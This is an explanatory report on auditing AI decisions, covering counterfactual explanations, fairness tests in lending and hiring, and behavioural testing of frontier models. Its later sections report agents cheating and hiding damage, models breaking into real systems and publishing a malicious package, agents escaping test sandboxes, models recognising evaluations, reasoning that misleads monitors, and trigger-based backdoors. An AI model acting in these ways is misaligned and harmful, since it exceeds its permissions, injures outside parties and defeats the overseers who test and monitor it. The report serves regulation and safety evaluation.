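Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on a model's answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in language models, edited the prompts and ran each version 30 times. Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing how the code worked, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

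A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a counterfactual explanation is a claim about how often the model gives a particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. A lender would need a similar rule, because if its model refuses the same application in 18 of 30 runs, the applicant might have been approved without changing anything.

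Distance is also harder to define. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, measured both how much of the text changed and how far its meaning shifted, and do not claim that any edit was the smallest possible. Deleting "no" from "no missed payments" is a tiny edit that greatly changes the facts. A lender should probably define its counterfactuals as changes to facts, then rewrite every passage that mentions those facts.

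Auditors also use counterfactuals to test whether a model's output changes with details that should make no difference, most often by swapping the name on a document. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on paired résumés and found that the direction of discrimination shifted between the 2023 and 2024 generations. Auditors may therefore learn little about a model's successor by auditing the current version.

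A name swap tests whether the name matters when the rest of the document stays the same, but not whether ethnicity matters, because other details can also reveal it. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that language models could infer an applicant's background even from résumés without identifying details, although this does not prove that the background would affect a hiring decision. A test of the final decision can also miss an effect of the name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing the name can alter how a model words its summary of a résumé, which occasionally changes the next reader's judgement.

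The format of the test matters too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correcting for the number of tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants had effects about as large as the demographic ones. A regulator who requires name-swap tests should therefore specify the format, preferably the one the deployed system uses.

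### Asking the model about itself

Instead of running these experiments, a lender could ask the language model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on problems small enough to check every possible input, such as predicting income from age and education. When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed their answer, but it was often useless because the change was much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a cheaper house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

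When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income problems, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest change only about 15% of the time.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open models and found that each doubling in size raised the share of working counterfactuals by about 12 percentage points. When they told a model to identify the key evidence before editing the text, its edits looked better because they were smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but fewer of them changed the model's answer.

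More recent models still make simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a misleading statement to a maths problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved correctly. Both models predicted that the statement would make no difference, but both gave the wrong answer in at least nine of ten runs when it was included.

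The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to explain their decisions on cases such as medical diagnoses, and had other models predict what each would decide in a slightly different case. They measured the benefit of the explanations as

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

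The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, but 5–15% of them misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They asked models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure. The models' predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave gave 0.28. Explaining one decision is a narrower task than forecasting general tendencies, so the two studies conflict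 less than they appear to. A lender needs to explain individual decisions, but an error rate of 5–15% would still mean many misleading letters.

Training can improve these predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their prompt experiments, and the models became better at predicting the effects of edits on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a trained model's account of itself can track later changes in its behaviour, even when the training data do not reflect them. Zeng and colleagues doubt that such gains consistently come from introspection.

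The source of the improvement matters little to an auditor, because the prediction is easy to test. Karvonen and colleagues note that, in their own task, one could just run the counterfactual. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost them about $1–2. At that price, a lender has little reason not to test the model's prediction before sending it to an applicant.

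## Testing decision systems by their outcomes

An auditor needs to know each person's result and group to run an outcome test, but nothing about the model's internals, so the auditor can run the test even when a neural network is hard to explain.

### From selection rates to a legal claim

The simplest outcome test compares selection rates, the share of each group that gets the job or the loan. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and whether a ratio falls above or below 0.8 does not settle whether there was discrimination.

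The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large if the system treated both groups alike. A common version calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

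The ratio and the significance test can disagree in either direction, as in these two invented cases.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 20 of 50 (40%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 0.70 | 1.27 | About 1 in 5 |
| Large car lender | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 5,700 of 10,000 (57%) | 0.95 | 4.31 | About 1 in 60,000 |

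The employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. It would have passed if it had selected three more women. The lender passes comfortably, but its gap is almost certainly real, and 300 more women would have got loans if it had approved women at the same rate as men. The ratio measures the size of a gap and the significance test measures the strength of the evidence for it, so a regulator should probably ask for both. Neither shows whether the gap is justified, since the women might, for example, have had more debt on average.

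Under the effects test, also called disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. As the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) summarises it, a company is liable if it has no legitimate reason for the practice or if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 42% of women, and 5.0% of the approved borrowers default. The lender retrains the model without the length of the applicant's current employment, which counts against people who have taken time off to raise children. The new model approves 59% of men and 50% of women, and 5.1% of borrowers default. The impact ratio has risen from 0.70 to 0.85, with one more default per thousand loans. Here the lender can use its freedom to choose among similar models to pick a fairer one, though Bordt and colleagues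 feared lenders would use that freedom to get convenient explanations. Because no statistical test can settle whether the extra default is acceptable, somebody still has to decide.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions for the card, and New York's financial regulator investigated the bank for discrimination against women.

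The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others equal. The regulator found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners, and in some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

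The result of such an analysis depends on which factors the analyst holds equal. If a woman has a short credit history because the mortgage was in her husband's name, comparing her with men who have equally short histories hides that disadvantage. The regulator noted that women and minorities generally still qualify for less credit than white men, and at higher cost, and it called for changes to credit scoring and lending law. Its finding clears Goldman Sachs of treating similar applicants differently, but does not show that credit histories are a fair basis for lending.

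The bank did worse on transparency. It could identify the factors, such as missed payments or high debts, behind every decision that people had complained about to the regulator, but it had not told the customers. Federal law requires lenders to explain a denial but not a disappointing credit limit. The bank had also made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped within days of the first complaints. These are failures of customer service, which can occur even when a system's decisions are lawful and its engineers can explain them.

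In June 2020, Apple and the bank introduced a programme that gives rejected applicants steps to follow, such as paying down card debt, and approves those who complete them satisfactorily. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which a counterfactual explanation is treated as a promise. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.

### False matches at Rite Aid

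Outcome tests can also count errors. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its false matches afterwards. The order banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

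The FTC relied on a general ban on unfair business practices, so it did not need the effects test. It also did not have to explain how the software compared faces. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Under that standard, a record of false accusations is direct evidence of harm, whichever group the customers belong to.

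### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, these employers must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for unequal results by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

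Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for example when the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that some employers say their tools do not meet this definition.

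An early compliance study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found only 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or exempt. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants.

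In the earlier study, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a 4% failure rate would produce about one low ratio per report. With that many comparisons, some low ratios are probably due to chance.

Many of the published figures reveal little about the employer's own hiring. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company may publish an audit that includes none of its own decisions. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real candidates, and some of these used randomly generated scores. With enough random scores, every group gets nearly the same result, regardless of how the tool scores real candidates.

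For tools that score candidates, the law requires comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could report equal shares above the median and still interview far fewer women than men.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Even with a working hotline, complaints seem a poor way to enforce this law, because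 a rejected candidate cannot see how the tool treated other candidates.

### Missing data and small groups

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits reported missing race or sex data for some applicants, and several had more applicants with missing data than without. They calculated how far this could change the results. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

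s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. Suppose another 20 applicants were of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40/120, or 33%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 60/120, or 50%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.

In the audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption. This falls to 28% if applicants with missing data belong to each group in the same proportions as other applicants. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

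US lenders face a similar problem, because outside mortgage lending they generally may not ask about an applicant's race. They often estimate it from surnames and addresses, and errors in these estimates can hide or exaggerate a gap in outcomes between racial groups.

Small groups may not appear in the results. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. Including them would not help much, because in a group of ten applicants, one decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. Pooling several years of data makes the groups larger, but may combine results from different versions of the tool.

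### Showing the auditor something else

A company that controls what the auditor sees can pass an outcome test without changing any of its decisions. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 42% of women. It gives the auditor 1,000 men's applications, 600 of them approved, and 1,000 women's applications, 550 of them approved. Every record is genuine, but the impact ratio appears to be 0.92 instead of 0.70. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample itself from the full list of applications, and can check that the list is complete by comparing the number of refusals on it with the number of refusal letters sent.

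The company could also let the auditor test a fairer model than the one it uses. To detect this, the auditor could collect past decisions directly from applicants and rerun their applications. If the two models agreed in 94% of cases, like the pair that Bordt and colleagues compared, 50 randomly chosen reruns would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one mismatch. A mismatch could have a legitimate cause, such as an update since the decision, so the company would have to keep old versions of the model. With a language model, the auditor would have to compare how often each result occurred over repeated runs.

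A cryptographic commitment like the one in ExpProof would make it harder for a lender to swap models, if applicants and auditors check their results against the same committed model. It would not stop the lender from replacing the model the day after the audit. Annual audits are especially vulnerable to this, and a continuous log of decisions would give better protection.

Auditors may cooperate in the deception or be too lenient, since the companies they audit often pay them. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the best-looking results. One auditor in their sample stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, even when most of the demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

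### The effects test leaves Regulation B

The effects test had been part of Regulation B since 1977. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing it, which took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an effects test. Neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic can still be unlawful, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

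The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rests mainly on the wording of the Act. In a 2015 case on the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers unequal effects if its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits its purpose. The Fair Housing Act has such language because it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this phrase does not refer to effects, and that earlier regulators relied solely on congressional reports. It also worries that the effects test encourages lenders to consider race or sex when they set policies, and discourages new products.

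Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics point out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established the effects test. A Senate report on the 1976 credit law cited that case and said courts could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". The National Fair Housing Alliance adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. Other critics note that punitive damages under the Act depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests some violations are not. The CFPB replies that the damages provision could refer to different degrees of intent.

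The CFPB's argument looks weakest when applied to the section of the Fair Housing Act that forbids discrimination in home loans. That section does not mention consequences either, yet the Supreme Court held in the same 2015 case that it covers unequal effects. The CFPB responds that the Court barely explained this point, and that a nearby exemption for property appraisers makes sense only if the law covers effects. The credit law has no comparable exemption. This distinction is reasonable, but a court could easily reject it. Two federal appeals courts have held that the credit law covers effects, though the CFPB considers their reasoning thin. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's legal interpretation.

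Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Both cases appear to be pending.

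The effects test still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's final rule also leaves state laws unchanged, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which highlights New Jersey as a state that recognises disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California and Massachusetts among the states with strict discrimination rules. The Massachusetts attorney general's case against Earnest included the allegation that it had failed to test its models. For hiring, the federal effects test from *Griggs* remains, and Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

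Car loans and credit cards generally fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so a borrower's protection from unintended discrimination may now depend on where she lives. On 20 July 2026, the gap at the large car lender in the earlier example (z = 4.31) would have been possible evidence of a Regulation B violation, but a day later it could at most help to prove intent. An outcome requirement therefore needs a legal standard of harm as well as a measurement.

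Proving intent is especially difficult with a neural network, which can learn to use an address as a stand-in for race without anyone wanting it to. An investigator would have to look for evidence of what the staff knew and wanted, such as emails or test reports. Using test reports this way might discourage lenders from testing, since a lender that finds a racial gap and keeps the model has created evidence someone could use against it.

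The two consultancies in the first lawsuit say that lenders have already cut back on fair-lending analysis or stopped buying it. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but their claim is plausible because liability was a major reason to pay for such tests. A legislature could require the tests directly, but if it set no standard for the results, the outcome would probably be the same as in New York City, where ratios are published but nobody has to act on them.

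## Behavioural testing of frontier models

A lender's outcome test covers one kind of decision and draws on a known list of applications. But many customers use a frontier model as an agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as repairing a database. The developer cannot list those tasks in advance or say how often each will come up. The harms can also be much rarer. A large lender refuses thousands of people a year, so an unequal refusal rate soon shows in the figures, but an agent might break into a stranger's computer only once in a million tasks.

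### Three million tests for one in a million

Suppose a model fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that gives a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n.

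About 300 tests without a failure are enough to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, as in the random checks of a lender's stated reasons. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. The model also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would need to be about one in 28 million.

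A developer could probably test a model on three million short questions, but an agent may work on one task for ten hours or more. Three million ten-hour runs would take about 3,400 years one after another, and months even with thousands running in parallel. A failure rate of one in a million is not an especially strict standard, since a model that handles ten million tasks a day would still fail about ten times a day.

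The bound also assumes that the auditor detects every failure. If the auditor's software detects only a share s of failures, a clean record bounds the rate at 3/(sn) instead. This share can be low. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on hacking exercises and found that 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up the answer online. An earlier review by the US standards institute NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a well-known set of such exercises. Different models and tasks may explain part of the gap, but NIST also warns that its current tool may miss cases.

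### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n bound holds only for tasks drawn in the same way as the tests. If a share w of real tasks is of a kind that the tests leave out, then

real failure rate = (1 − w) × rate on covered tasks + w × rate on other tasks

Suppose the tests justify claiming a failure rate of one in a million for the tasks they cover. Suppose also that one real task in a thousand is impossible to complete because the network is misconfigured, and that no test covered this. If the model does something harmful in half of those cases, its failure rate in real use is about 500 in a million. Another three million tests of the original kind would not reveal this.

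Attackers cause a similar problem because they choose inputs to provoke failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public competition in November 2026 in which 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The cheating rate depends on the instructions, even for a fixed set of tasks. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and listed the consequences, cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%. But the strictest prompt made four of the models cheat more. A measured rate therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and tools, and a customer who changes the instructions may get a different rate.

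### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its tracker in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The benchmark tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of every variant.

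| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating one scenario does little to help predict behaviour in a new one, so for that purpose the effective number of tests may be closer to 25 than to the number of runs. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still be prone to cheat in up to 11% of similar ones.

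Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Good results on cheating do not imply good results on other risks. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for not cheating.

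### Tests that reached real companies

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The developer Anthropic runs such exercises before releasing a model, without its products' usual filters against hacking. In 2026 it discovered that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during exercises built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic examined the cases in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents and seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each.

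In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

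Anthropic then edited the record and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. When the record contained stronger evidence that the network was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. The only edit that stopped it from uploading the package by the original route was a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic had first described the incidents as close to operational failures, because the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

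Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It correctly identified a company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because its name resembled that of the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A banner saying that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%. A test that varied only how real the surroundings looked would have missed the banner's effect on this model.

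A third incident shows that a single run can make a model look better behaved than it usually is. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

Anthropic's audits before release had missed all this. None of its cybersecurity tests had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the auditing software is designed to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and this time it was right. The test therefore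 cannot show whether the same model would hold back if the surroundings were real, and the PyPI incident gives some reason to doubt that it would.

Other developers' models have caused similar trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

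### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently when its prompt resembles a test, so test results may not show how it behaves in real use. Models have become good at telling the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Each model's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

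These scores measure what a model can detect when asked, which may exceed what it detects unprompted. The real conversations came from public sources, so they may not match any company's traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the verdict. Every model that judged the transcripts rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use.

A regulator needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far language models' own values skew their answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that it was part of a test greatly reduced this bias. In experiments described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, deleting references to a test from a model's reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. By contrast, *A Calibrated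 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that stating that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The possible effect on the statistics is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails those, but fails the others at its real rate p. The measured rate is then (1 − r)p, so n clean tests show only that

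p ≤ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

Three million tests without a failure can support a claim that the model's failure rate is at most one in a million. If the model recognises 90% of them as tests, they support only a claim of at most ten in a million, and if it recognises all of them, they support no claim. The share of tests the model recognises cannot be determined from an AUROC score, because the score measures the model's ability to recognise tests, while the share depends on how the model uses that ability during testing.

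A behavioural test may make a model look better or worse than it is. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by a policy research group, says that a model might hide dangerous skills in a capability test and, in a test of conduct, look more trustworthy than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Mythos 5 acted on the same conclusion when it was no longer in a simulation. A regulator therefore can't treat test results as a cautious estimate and add a safety margin.

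### Narrowing the gap

Auditors can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them. One method is to take a real conversation, delete the last answer and let the model being tested write its own. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original model even when the auditor replaces up to nine messages, and they recommend using conversations from the same family of models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so adding realistic detail may be the wrong approach.

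For agents, the most realistic test environment is the real internet, where mistakes can hurt people outside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. A regulator who insisted on full realism would risk more such incidents, so safe testing probably has to differ in some ways from real use.

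Monitoring after release covers what the model does for real users, so it avoids the difference between tests and real use. It can also cover far more cases than a test. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly of its own tests and training, for further break-ins. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that average means little because probably very few of those runs combined an open connection with a task the model could not solve.

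A model's reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage or recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the network was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A rule that requires monitoring should therefore also require the company to test the monitor on known incidents, with and without the model's reasoning.

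Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which its software rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed. Users also can't report failures they don't notice, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent in the collected cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so a developer that checked the logs could have caught them all.

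Government institutes can test models and publish the results without depending on a developer's fees or goodwill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds, and it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a result about a model's abilities. In one test that was accidentally impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. But government testers still depend on the developer for access, and AISI did not have the full written reasoning of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A model may also recognise that it is being tested as easily in a government test as in any other.

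### What a clean record certifies

Under an outcome requirement, the developer of a frontier model can certify a limit on the model's measured behaviour under stated conditions. For example, a developer might certify that a particular version of its model, with fixed instructions and tools, took none of the actions on a forbidden list in 3,000 tasks drawn at random from a sealed collection. If the monitoring missed no forbidden actions, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the model would take one in fewer than 0.1% of tasks drawn from that collection. The developer would need new evidence for a new version of the model, a new set of tools or a new kind of customer.

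Requiring behavioural tests is still worthwhile because they are much better at exposing a bad model than at clearing a good one. An agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs has a 98% chance of cheating at least once in four independent runs. A regulator could block or restrict a model on that evidence without knowing how it works, but 3,000 clean tasks would not be enough evidence to approve a model for running a power grid.

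Some failures will not show up in any practical number of tests. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so an auditor who tries them at random has almost no chance of finding the right one, and monitoring would catch the misbehaviour only after somebody had used the string. A model that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them would look just as safe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised the test while it was working.

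Most cheating is visible in a model's actions. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning, but the logs recorded the actions. An auditor needs access to the internals mainly to detect what does not appear as an action during the test, such as a model's unstated conclusion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signals inside six open models that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Ivanov quotes results from a report on a Claude model in which researchers suppressed a similar signal and misaligned behaviour rose moderately, an effect that the model's ordinary test score could not have shown.

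## Model risk management in banks

Tests can miss a model's worst failures, so regulators also look at how companies build and check their models. Banks have the longest experience with this kind of requirement. The main US rules date from 4 April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

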